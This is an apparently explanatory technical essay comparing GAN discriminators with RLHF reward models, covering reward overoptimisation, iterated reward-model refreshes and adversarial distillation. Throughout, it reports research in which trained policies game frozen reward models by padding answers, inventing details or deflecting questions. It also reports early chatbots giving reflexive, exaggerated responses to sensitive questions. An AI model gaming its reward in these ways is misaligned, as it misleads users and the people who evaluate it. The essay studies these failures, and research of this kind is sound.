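$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where s is the current situation, or state, a is an action, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes that action. The policy supplies π, and only f is learned. When the policy matches the expert, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but that is possible only if f equals log π. If an expert turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, f is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, so f keeps information that D has lost.

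However, this f rewards copying the expert's actions in one particular environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into a reward for being in a state and a second term for how promising each state is. They proved that the first part equals the true reward plus a constant, on three main conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward can use only the state.
- The possible moves between states connect all the states with one another, in a precise sense that they define. (Exact recovery also requires moves with predictable results.)

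They tested the learned rewards by training new policies on them, as McKinney and colleagues later did, but in altered environments. In a maze with the wall moved, only the state-only reward consistently led a new agent to the goal. The other learned rewards sent agents along the old, now blocked route. In another test, a simulated four-legged "ant" had its two front legs shrunk and disabled. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl with its back legs and scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for the imitation policy carried over from the original ant. An image GAN couldn't directly copy this way of recovering a reward, because its generator doesn't provide a probability for each image.

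Azadi and colleagues used finished discriminators to discard some of a generator's samples, aiming to improve the output without training the generator further. This can work because real training stops short of the ideal end point. A discriminator may detect an error that the generator's network can't easily fix, or the engineers may have stopped training too soon.

The method keeps each generated image with a probability equal to its density ratio divided by the largest ratio of any image. In the example, before the generator found X, the ratios for A, B and C were 1.25, 0.75 and 1, so the method keeps every A, 60% of Bs and 80% of Cs. Out of 100 generated images, that leaves 40 As, 24 Bs and 16 Cs, which match the real proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A simpler rule that kept only images with a ratio of at least 1 would have removed every B.

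In practice, the discriminator first needs more training against the finished generator. In an experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, Azadi and colleagues added a layer to the discriminator and trained it on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones. They also had to relax the rule for keeping images, because 98.9% of images would otherwise have had less than a one in 10,000 chance of being kept. The relaxed rule no longer guarantees the right proportions.

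It still improved the samples. On a test with 25 clusters of points, the share of high-quality samples rose from 70% to 90%, and the generator covered as many clusters as before. On ImageNet, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) fell from 14.79 to 13.57 according to the results table, although the abstract gives 13.75. FID compares the averages and spread of an image-recognition network's features for real and generated images, so a lower score means a closer match.

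Filtering is much safer than training against the same frozen discriminator. The filter scores only images that the generator already makes, which are the kind the discriminator was trained on, and the generator never adapts to the scores. A wrong score for an image does no harm if the generator never makes that image. Some related methods are riskier. *Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs* (2021) describes one that changes each sample to raise the discriminator's score. Large enough changes could lead to the errors that filtering avoids.

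A density ratio can also serve as a reward during training, provided that the discriminator is updated as the generator changes. In *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reward to train a fast text generator to match a slower teacher model. They first trained the discriminator alone, then alternated between updating it and the generator.

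### How good the images became

The best-known GANs appeared within about five years of the original paper. BigGAN, from late 2018, made detailed 512-pixel images across all of ImageNet's categories. The StyleGAN family did particularly well on single subjects such as faces. According to Gwern Branwen's essay *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned*, strong constraints on StyleGAN 2's networks made its training stable but left it poor at handling datasets with many kinds of object. Diffusion models then took the lead. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, reports that diffusion models steered by a classifier beat a deeper version of BigGAN on FID.

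Researchers disagree about why GANs faded. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, blame unstable training and difficulty in scaling up. Branwen argues that researchers moved on because of fashion, and points out that BigGAN trained without diverging on about 300 million images. Lin and colleagues' experiments favour the first explanation, at least for newer kinds of network. When they tried adversarial training from scratch with a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, it diverged. They attributed this to the GAN objective, which requires the generator to match the distribution of images but doesn't specify which noise should become which image, so the generator keeps drifting between equally good pairings. Penalising the generator for moving far from the input noise made training stable.

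GANs have kept an advantage in one-step generation, since a GAN runs its network once to produce an image and a diffusion model usually runs its many times. R3GAN, a simplified GAN from 2024, renewed interest in GANs. Lin and colleagues then reached an FID of 2.38 on 256-pixel ImageNet images with a single step, which they reported as a new best for one-step models of that kind. With a much deeper network, they reached 1.94.

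Methods without a learned discriminator have since overtaken them on this benchmark. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reported 1.29 in May, and *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.19 in October. Park and colleagues first train a network to clean up noisy images. They then compare batches of its output with batches of real images, using the features of frozen networks, and adjust the generator to bring the two closer together. Their loss includes a term that pushes generated images apart.

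This method helps separate the effect of retraining from the effect of matching a distribution. Its feature networks stay fixed, yet the generator doesn't collapse onto one image, which suggests that much of the protection against collapse comes from matching a distribution. But the method still has something like a discriminator's best response, because it recalculates how to pair generated images with real ones for every batch.

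The FID figures need some caution because FID itself relies on a frozen network. Park and colleagues note that another method reached an FID of 0.72 by training directly to reduce the Fréchet distance, and they excluded it from their comparison. They also evaluated their own model with five feature networks not used in its training, and it still beat the other models they tested.

Adversarial training is still common in distillation, which turns a slow diffusion model into a fast one. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes a common design in which the discriminator is a frozen copy of the diffusion model with small trainable parts on top. Most methods combine the adversarial loss with other losses. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) compared seven earlier one-step versions of SDXL, a widely used diffusion model, and all seven combined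 an adversarial component with something else.

Li and colleagues used only an adversarial loss, with real photographs as the reference data. Their one-step model reached an FID of 11.03 on a standard set of image captions, compared with 19.29 for the original SDXL. They chose which version to report by its FID, which biases that figure in their favor, and their one-step version of another diffusion model scored slightly below the original on human preference. The SDXL model began as a copy of the original, so the result doesn't show that a GAN could learn the same task from scratch.

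Li and colleagues also found a weakness in discriminators that retrain only in part. Their discriminator passes images through a frozen network and then through a random mixing of that network's features, which designers usually choose once and keep. With a fixed mixing, the images improved quickly and then slowly got worse, even though the discriminator still separated real images from generated ones by a wide margin. When they switched to a new random mixing, that margin fell from about 5 to about 0. A simple classifier also distinguished real images from generated ones more easily with a new mixing than with the old one, which suggests that the old mixing had hidden the generator's remaining errors.

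Choosing a new mixing every 5,000 steps, while keeping what the discriminator had learned, improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. Two standard remedies for overfitting barely changed the FID. Li and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, but it fits the pattern of frozen judges, in that the trainable parts kept learning while the generator's errors persisted where the fixed part made them hard to detect.

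## How does refreshing a reward model in RLHF compare?

Refreshing a reward model takes more time and money than retraining a discriminator, because people usually have to compare the policy's latest outputs first. Developers therefore refresh reward models much less often than GANs update their discriminators, so the policy trains for longer against each version and is more likely to exploit that version's errors. Experiments suggest that even a few refreshes prevent the worst overoptimisation, but not all of it.

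### Labels before training or during it

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the timing of the labels matters by comparing their usual method with a version whose reward model used only comparisons from the beginning of training. A program with access to the true reward gave both versions the same number of labels, 700 for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game.

The version with only early labels performed poorly. In Pong, it sometimes led the policy to avoid losing points without trying to score, so the two sides hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues explained that a policy visits different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained only on early clips learns only part of the true reward. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

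However, they slowed the labelling as training went on. The rate was inversely proportional to the time already spent training, so they collected as many new labels between steps 1 million and 2 million as between steps 10 million and 20 million. This gave the reward model a reasonable start and still let it adapt to new behaviour later.

In these tasks, a contractor needed three to five seconds to compare two short clips. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Comparing two long chatbot answers takes much more work.

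### Weekly refreshes for chatbots

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refreshed the reward models they used to train chatbots at Anthropic. They first measured how a fixed reward model fails. They split their preference comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. The two models gave the policy similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model it was training against gave it higher scores than the other did, which suggests the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were more robust to this.

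Bai and colleagues blamed a shortage of high-scoring training data, since few of the responses people had compared were as good as the ones the policy was now writing. To fix this, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this cycle roughly once a week.

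Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to ones trained on a fixed dataset. But the refreshed policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two policies that differed only in their reward models' data, with about 44,000 comparisons in each dataset. One dataset came entirely from the original models. The other was split evenly between the original models, models that used an early reward model to pick the best of several responses, and policies from the weekly cycle. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data.

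This is good evidence that fresh data helps for reasons other than its volume alone. It is weaker evidence for refreshing on the current policy's own output, because only a third of the mixed data came from the weekly policies and another third came from a simpler way of getting better responses.

Each refresh also gave the reward model a harder task. The final reward model predicted the winner in 74% of pairs from the original models, but in only 67% of pairs from the weekly policies. A discriminator's task also gets harder as the generator improves. Bai and colleagues also worried that RLHF would make a policy's responses less varied, and so the next batch of comparisons less varied too. They partly addressed this by showing crowdworkers responses from several versions of the policy at once.

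Refreshing a reward model corrects only the errors that the labellers' instructions allow them to point out. In Bai and colleagues' early work, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, for example recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. To collect data on harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and then choose the *more* harmful of two responses. A flat refusal is rarely the more harmful response, and the comparisons contained almost no information about what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request would look like, so collecting more of them would not have fixed the problem. Bai and colleagues partly solved it by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response in future.

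*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on building its family of chat models, describes refreshes on a larger scale. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared responses from two versions of the model, and recorded how strongly they preferred the better one. Meta collected these comparisons in weekly batches, over 1.4 million in all. Before each new round of training, it collected comparisons of responses from the latest versions to keep the reward models accurate.

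They trained five successive versions this way. For the first four, they used a gentler method than PPO, in which the current model writes several answers to each prompt and the chat model is trained on the one the reward model scores highest. The third version was trained only on answers from the second, and it was worse than earlier versions at some things, such as writing rhyming lines of poetry. From then on, the researchers included the best answers from all earlier versions. They reported that this fixed the problem but gave no figures.

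The Llama 2 researchers also kept public comparisons in the reward models' training data, even though the responses came from other models. They saw no harm from this and thought it might help prevent exploitation. The reward models' accuracy depended heavily on how different the two responses were. On helpfulness, the reward model agreed with annotators about 81% of the time when one response was significantly better, but about 55% of the time when the difference was negligible, barely better than guessing. So as a policy improves and its responses become more alike in quality, each new label is likely to be less useful.

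Successive versions of Llama 2 improved, but each also had more labels than the last, so the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of refreshing. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to running the same cycle with open models, also notes that outsiders lack full access to the data and training details behind Anthropic's and Meta's results.

### How far can a policy move on one reward model?

Human labels are too expensive for researchers to check a policy's true quality at hundreds of points during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI instead used a gold reward model of the kind described earlier, with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then trained policies against the proxies.

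They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. During reinforcement learning, the gold reward closely followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where the starting policy's gold reward is set to 0. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. A higher α makes the gold reward rise faster, and a higher β makes it turn down sooner. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, or about 7 nats. It is back to 0 when d is 7.4, or about 55 nats, and then becomes negative. The proxy reward would give no sign of this decline.

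Larger proxies had a lower β and almost the same α, so their policies could move further before the gold reward fell. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons without finding a formula for its effect, so developers can't use the curve to calculate how far a policy can safely move for a given number of labels.

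Gao, Schulman and Hilton linked α and β to two kinds of error. They associated α with random noise. The policy gains partly by choosing responses whose scores are too high by chance, so gold reward still rises, but more slowly than proxy reward. Other errors appear only when the policy's responses become unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. These errors can make gold reward fall, and they are mostly responsible for β.

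Refreshing should help with the second kind of error, because it adds the policy's new responses to the training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$, and the total is

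$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The gain over a single round is βd log k. In the example above, a policy that has moved to d = 7.4 has a gold reward of 0 after one round, 2.6 after two rounds and 5.1 after four. The formula also implies that k rounds reach a peak k times as high as one round, so it must fail beyond some number of rounds, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton said. They left testing the assumptions to later work.

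In an online discussion about GANs, one of the three authors noted that the reward models in their main experiments had trained only on samples from the original policy, whereas a GAN discriminator constantly trains on new samples. Repeatedly retraining the reward model on new samples is closer to GAN training, and the author expected less overoptimisation in that case. The author also thought that mode collapse was largely unrelated to overoptimisation, and that the experiments probably understated how much overoptimisation occurs with human labellers. One reason to agree with the last point is that the gold model's labels are correct by definition, while people can be misled.

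### Four rounds of refreshing

Wolf and colleagues ran the missing experiment with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of the labellers. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the gold model picked the better response in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy on the results and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds and evaluated the policies on 2,000 instructions not used in training.

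In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, falling below zero. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distances for every refresh method compared.

The experiments compared training the reward model on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, on 1,000 sampled from all the rounds so far, and on all the comparisons pooled together. Pooling worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, though, the pooled set contained 4,000 comparisons, so much of its advantage probably came from its size. This fits the earlier finding that reward models learn little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

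The reward model trained only on the latest comparisons gives better evidence about the effect of retraining itself. It had as many labels in the fourth round as in the first, but the gold reward no longer collapsed. The labels now covered responses from a policy that had already trained against a reward model, and this seems to have been enough to prevent the collapse. Together with the controlled comparison by Bai and colleagues, this result is strong evidence that refreshing works partly because of which responses people label.

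Most of the gain came early, and improvements flattened after three rounds. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth, whichever method Wolf and colleagues used. They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two sets of scores drifted apart again once the policy's responses moved beyond the kind in the reward model's training data, and they did so fastest in the first round. Each refresh let the policy move further before the reward model became unreliable, but none prevented this entirely.

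Wolf and colleagues also tried combining reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their parameters. With the smaller proxies, none of these was clearly better than using the newest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling all the data by the fourth round.

It is unclear whether the cycle would ever settle. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if developers can train a policy against it, retrain it on the results, and get the same reward model back. This is comparable to the ideal end point of a GAN, where retraining the discriminator changes nothing. A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under certain conditions, including that small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's output. Reinforcement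 learning can break this condition, because a slight change in scores may lead to a very different policy. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for RLHF, although the cycle could still settle in practice.

The models in these experiments are tiny compared with commercial ones, and all the instructions came from one dataset. It would be useful to see whether the gains also level off after three rounds in larger models with human labellers.

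### Why it helps to start the policy again

At the start of each round, a developer can continue training the latest policy or restart from the supervised model. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds despite further refreshes of the reward model. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters gave steady improvement from round to round, but it could not recover runs that had overoptimised badly.

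Wolf and colleagues attributed the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning the policy's responses had become much less varied. Reinforcement learning can make a response more likely only if the policy produces it. Suppose a policy has learned to pad 999 of every 1,000 answers, and a refreshed reward model now scores padded answers low. A batch of 256 answers will usually contain no concise one to reinforce, and since almost every answer gets a similarly low score, the policy learns little about what to do instead. The supervised model still writes many kinds of answer, so a policy that starts from it can find the better ones.

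A GAN generator usually has an advantage over a language model because the derivatives it receives can indicate how to change an image even if every image in the batch has the same flaw. This may partly explain why a GAN can keep training the same generator after each discriminator update, while a language model sometimes does better if its training starts over.

Restarting from the supervised model also puts the policy back in a region where the reward model has data. The first batch of comparisons came from the supervised model and later batches came from policies that had moved away from it, so a reward model trained on all of them has examples from the whole route a new policy is likely to take. Pooling the data probably avoids the problem McKinney and colleagues suspected, in which a reward model trained mostly on skilled behaviour gives a new agent little guidance.

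The disadvantage is that each new policy must relearn what the previous one had learned. Wolf and colleagues noted that this limits how much a policy can gain from continued training. It also adds to the computation that frequent refreshes require. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure that retrains the reward model and policy from their starting points every 400 batches, using all the comparisons collected so far. Shorter intervals give better results, but the repeated training soon takes much more computation. Four rounds process two and a half times as much data as a single round on the full set, and eight rounds process four and a half times as much. The study's own algorithm instead updates the existing models a little whenever new comparisons arrive, which is closer to how a GAN trains.

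### Refreshing without new labels

Developers who can't afford new labels may be able to make better use of old ones. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) periodically paused training and retrained the reward model on the examples in an existing preference dataset closest to the current policy's output. Their "inverse alignment problem" is to find the best reward model for a fixed policy and a fixed preference dataset, whereas ordinary RLHF optimizes the policy for a fixed reward model.

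At each pause, the policy answered the prompts in the preference set, and a separate network measured how similar each answer was in style to the winning and losing responses. Krishna and Sahoo kept up to 2,000 of the closest pairs and retrained the reward model on them. Retraining on a pair pushed the reward model to discourage something the policy was currently doing if the policy's answer resembled the losing response, and to encourage it if the answer resembled the winning one.

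They used GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 345 million parameters, and about 75,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset. Their baselines were policies trained in the ordinary way, one with a reward model trained on 2,000 random comparisons and one with a reward model trained on about 75,000. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then chose the more helpful answer in 1,000 head-to-head contests. After the second round, the new policies won this often:

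| Pairs used to retrain the reward model | Wins against the 2,000-pair baseline | Wins against the 75,000-pair baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses similar to the policy's | 55% | 41% |
| Half with a similar winner, half with a similar loser | 53% | 55% |
| Similar loser only | 57% | 55% |
| Similar winner only | 59% | 41% |

All four versions beat the small baseline, and two of them beat the large one with a total of 4,000 comparisons. After the first round, none won more than 40% of its contests with the large baseline. The pattern is hard to explain because the version that did best against the small baseline was one of the two worst against the large one. Krishna and Sahoo acknowledged that they trained for only two rounds, on a small model, without human evaluators.

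The method is also limited by its old preference set. If a policy discovers an exploit unlike anything in that set, the closest pairs won't be very close, and they won't include a label that corrects the exploit. The exploit is like image X in the made-up GAN example, except that it never gets a new label to correct it.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that updates the reward model during reinforcement learning from the policy's own responses, again without new human labels. At each step, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt. The reward model adjusts its scoring by contrasting them, then supplies new rewards for the policy's next update. This makes updates frequent enough but leaves open where the corrections come from. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes an experiment in which rewards generated entirely by the model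 itself often failed to produce a reliable judge. The survey concludes that preference data from people is still necessary. This is plausible, because without outside information, nothing would push a reward model to lower a high score it already gives an exploit.

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model reads the policy's responses during training, especially those that training is currently reinforcing. When it detects a pattern that looks like exploitation, it writes a description, and the training system penalises responses that show the pattern from the next batch onwards. This can close a loophole much faster than a new round of labelling, but only if the separate model recognises the exploit.

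### What developers do now

It is hard to tell from published sources how often developers refresh their reward models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents repeated updates as normal, describing RLHF as "rarely a single pass" in production systems. Wolf and colleagues likewise described iterated RLHF as widespread in industry, but their three examples date from 2022 or earlier.

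*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training a language model, takes a simpler approach. It trains the policy against an existing open reward model with 8 billion parameters and collects no new human labels. The prompts come from Anthropic's public dataset, but the recipe ignores that dataset's preference labels. To discourage padding, it subtracts a penalty that grows with the length of the response. This approach is cheap, and because open reward models are widely available, it is an easy option for developers without a labelling budget.

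A fixed length penalty may not be a good substitute for checking the policy's output. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares reward models to regulators who pay for qualities they can't verify. Policies trained against one reward model learned to invent specific details, while policies trained against another learned to deflect questions. In these experiments, a separate model rated answers as lower quality when training used a length penalty or an ensemble of different reward models than when it used neither.

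Auditing some responses with a trusted reward worked better, as long as the penalties were frequent and small. A penalty of 1 point on half of all responses lowers a policy's average reward as much as a penalty of 25 points on one response in fifty, but the frequent small penalties raised the quality of the answers and the rare large ones barely changed it. This experiment tested penalties, but it suggests that a developer with a limited number of trusted labels might do better to spread them throughout training than to use them in a few large batches. Christiano and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared labels collected early with labels collected throughout training.

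### Where the comparison with GANs breaks down

| | GAN discriminator | Refreshed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | A program that marks images as real or generated | People who compare outputs, or a model standing in for them |
| Cost of labels | Almost nothing | About $36 for 5,000 pairs of short clips, and much more for long answers |
| Time between retrainings | Usually one generator update | About a week for Bai and colleagues; 6,000 PPO steps for Wolf and colleagues |
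| Movement between retrainings | One small step | Sometimes more than 200 nats |
| Model under training after a refresh | Continues from its latest version | Often starts again from the supervised model |
| Target | The whole distribution of real data | The highest-scoring response to each prompt |
| KL penalty | None in the standard game | Limits movement from the starting model, but is often very weak |

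GANs and RLHF would still have different targets even if labels were free. Retraining a discriminator pushes the generator towards the variety of the real data, but refreshing a reward model doesn't do this to the policy. The best policy for any reward model, even a perfect one, always writes the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. This is often what users want, since someone who asks a factual question needs one good answer, not a representative sample.

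In theory, the KL penalty changes this target from a single answer to a distribution. The policy that earns the highest penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where β is now the size of the penalty, as in the RLHF objective, and not the β in the overoptimisation curve. If β is 1 and two responses were equally likely at the start, a response with a one-point lead ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other, so both survive. With a β of 0.001, the value that Bai and colleagues used, a one-point lead makes it e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. At that setting the ideal policy would practically always write the top-scoring response.

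The penalty also did little to hold the policy back during training. Bai and colleagues' policies usually stayed within 100 nats of the starting model, so the penalty lowered their reward by at most 0.1 points, and they thought it might be unnecessary. Wolf and colleagues used a β of 0.0001, which lowers the reward by 0.02 points for a move of 200 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. So in practice, the length of each round largely determines how far the policy moves before the next refresh. A developer who wanted to take small steps, as a GAN does, would need shorter rounds and more frequent labels. Developers can avoid paying for those labels by training the language model against a discriminator that uses human writing or a teacher model's answers as its reference data.

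## What happens when a language model trains against a discriminator that trains back?

The most direct test of using a discriminator to reward a language model comes from distillation, in which a small *student* model learns to imitate a larger *teacher*. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Chi and colleagues built Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) for teachers such as OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which return text but not token probabilities.

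When developers have only the teacher's text, they usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. The student then practises continuing text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. With the teacher's probabilities, developers could let the student write its own answers and correct them word by word. GAD uses a discriminator in place of the missing probabilities, so the student can still learn from what it writes.

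### How the student and the discriminator train

For a prompt x, let $y_t$ be the teacher's answer and $y_s$ the student's. Both networks train on the same quantity:

$$\max_G \min_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(D(x, y_t) - D(x, y_s)\big)\big]$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss from RLHF, with the teacher's answer always counted as the winner. The discriminator D lowers the loss by scoring the teacher's answer further above the student's, and the student G raises it by getting higher scores for its own answers. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that turns the network's final state into a single number.

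Each training step has three parts:

1. The student writes eight answers to each prompt.
2. The discriminator scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) makes the better ones likelier. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's spread, so only an answer's standing within its group matters.
3. The discriminator trains on eight pairs per prompt, each matching one of the student's answers with the teacher's answer.

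Before this loop begins, both networks warm up for one pass through the 200,000 training prompts. The student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Two adversarial passes follow, for about 2,400 steps in total. Without the warm-up, the student's answers are so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator separates them easily, and the student learns little from its scores. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 50.8 with the full procedure, 49.7 without its own warm-up and 49.0 without the discriminator's, slightly below the 49.2 from fine-tuning alone.

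A stronger discriminator did not help either. When Ye and colleagues paired a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8.

To produce these scores, GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, wrote its own answer to each test question and then rated both that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The reported number is the student's share of the combined rating, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. On 500 held-out questions from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the teacher scored 51.7 and the students scored:

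| Student | Before distillation | Fine-tuned on the teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD also scored highest on three question sets from other sources, where fine-tuning sometimes made the students worse. Human raters preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all match-ups. The fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter student shared more short phrases with the teacher than the GAD student did but scored lower, which suggests that fine-tuning copied the teacher's wording more than its quality.

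The scores probably overstate every method's performance a little. Ye and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length. A run that began padding its answers late in training could therefore still get a good score from an earlier checkpoint.

### The same kind of judge, frozen and unfrozen

Ye and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator. They fine-tuned a student for one pass, then trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes while the student stayed fixed. Next, they froze the discriminator and used it as the student's reward. After about 300 steps, the student began to write very long answers of up to 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while the teacher's answers on the LMSYS test questions averaged 329. The co-trained version ran for thousands of steps with no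 such jump in length.

The frozen discriminator had trained on many of the student's answers, but all of them came from before the student began training on the reward. Probably few of them were anywhere near 1,300 tokens long, so the discriminator had little training in giving rambling answers low scores. When the student learned to write long answers because they scored well, the discriminator was not updated to correct the error.

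The co-trained students did not match the teacher's length either. On the LMSYS questions, all five wrote longer answers than both the teacher and their own starting models, and the 14-billion-parameter student averaged 439 tokens, a third more than the teacher. Ye and colleagues describe GAD as keeping the original model's length distribution, which fits some of the other question sets better. A discriminator can easily detect a difference in length, and a student that matched the teacher's distribution would not show one. Retraining the discriminator seems to have kept length from growing out of control, but the answers were still moderately longer than the teacher's.

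Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Cooper* on mathematics problems, where a program can check many of the answers. Their judge is a reward model that reads a question, the known correct answer and the policy's solution, then estimates whether the solution is right. A simpler option is to use rules that extract the final answer and compare it with the known one. On a test set, 345 of the 360 solutions the rules accepted were correct, a precision of 96%. But the rules accepted only 345 of the 549 correct solutions, or 63%, because they rejected many written in an unexpected format.

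Hong and colleagues used the rules to supply training labels and the reward model to score the policy. At each step, the policy writes 16 solutions to a problem and trains on the reward model's scores. The system then picks one solution that passes the rules, and an assistant language model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. After a check against the rules confirms that the rewrite is wrong, the reward model trains to score the original above it. If no solution passes the rules, the reward model does not train on that problem.

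They trained two small language models in this way and averaged their accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.93% | 38.50% |
| Rules alone | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.17% | 24.80% |
| Updated reward model | 58.02% | 42.69% |

Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.91% for the Qwen policy trained against a frozen reward model, but the five scores in that row average 29.17%. Both figures are far below the starting model's average. Around step 120, the frozen reward model's scores for the policy jumped to nearly 1.0, the maximum, while the policy's accuracy on one of the test sets started to fall. When the reward model was updated during training, its scores stayed around 0.5 and the policy's accuracy kept rising.

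The advantage over the rules alone was only about half a point for each model. A developer who already has a reliable checker gains little accuracy from adding a learned judge, but the comparison is still strong evidence against freezing the judge if one is used.

It is less clear how the updates prevented exploitation. In a GAN, the generator's exploits enter the discriminator's training data labelled as generated. In Cooper, both members of each training pair derive from a correct solution, so a wrong solution that fools the reward model never appears there as a bad example. The updates may work by repeatedly teaching the reward model to compare the final answer with the known one, which would make many tricks less effective. The reward model's accuracy on its general test set stayed at about 89.7% throughout, so the updates don't appear to have improved it broadly.

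### A reward that moves with every update

GAD's discriminator implicitly estimates a density ratio, as the original GAN's does. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the Bradley–Terry loss and uses the result to explain why training can be erratic.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the student gives it 20% of the time. The teacher writes A while the student writes B in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Whenever the two answers differ, A therefore wins 16 times out of 17. The Bradley–Terry model fits those odds best when A's score is log 16, or 2.77, above B's. For any number of possible answers, the same argument gives the best score

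$$r^*(x, y) = \log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where τ is the teacher's probability of giving answer y, q is the probability of y among the student answers in the discriminator's training data, and c(x) is a constant that doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

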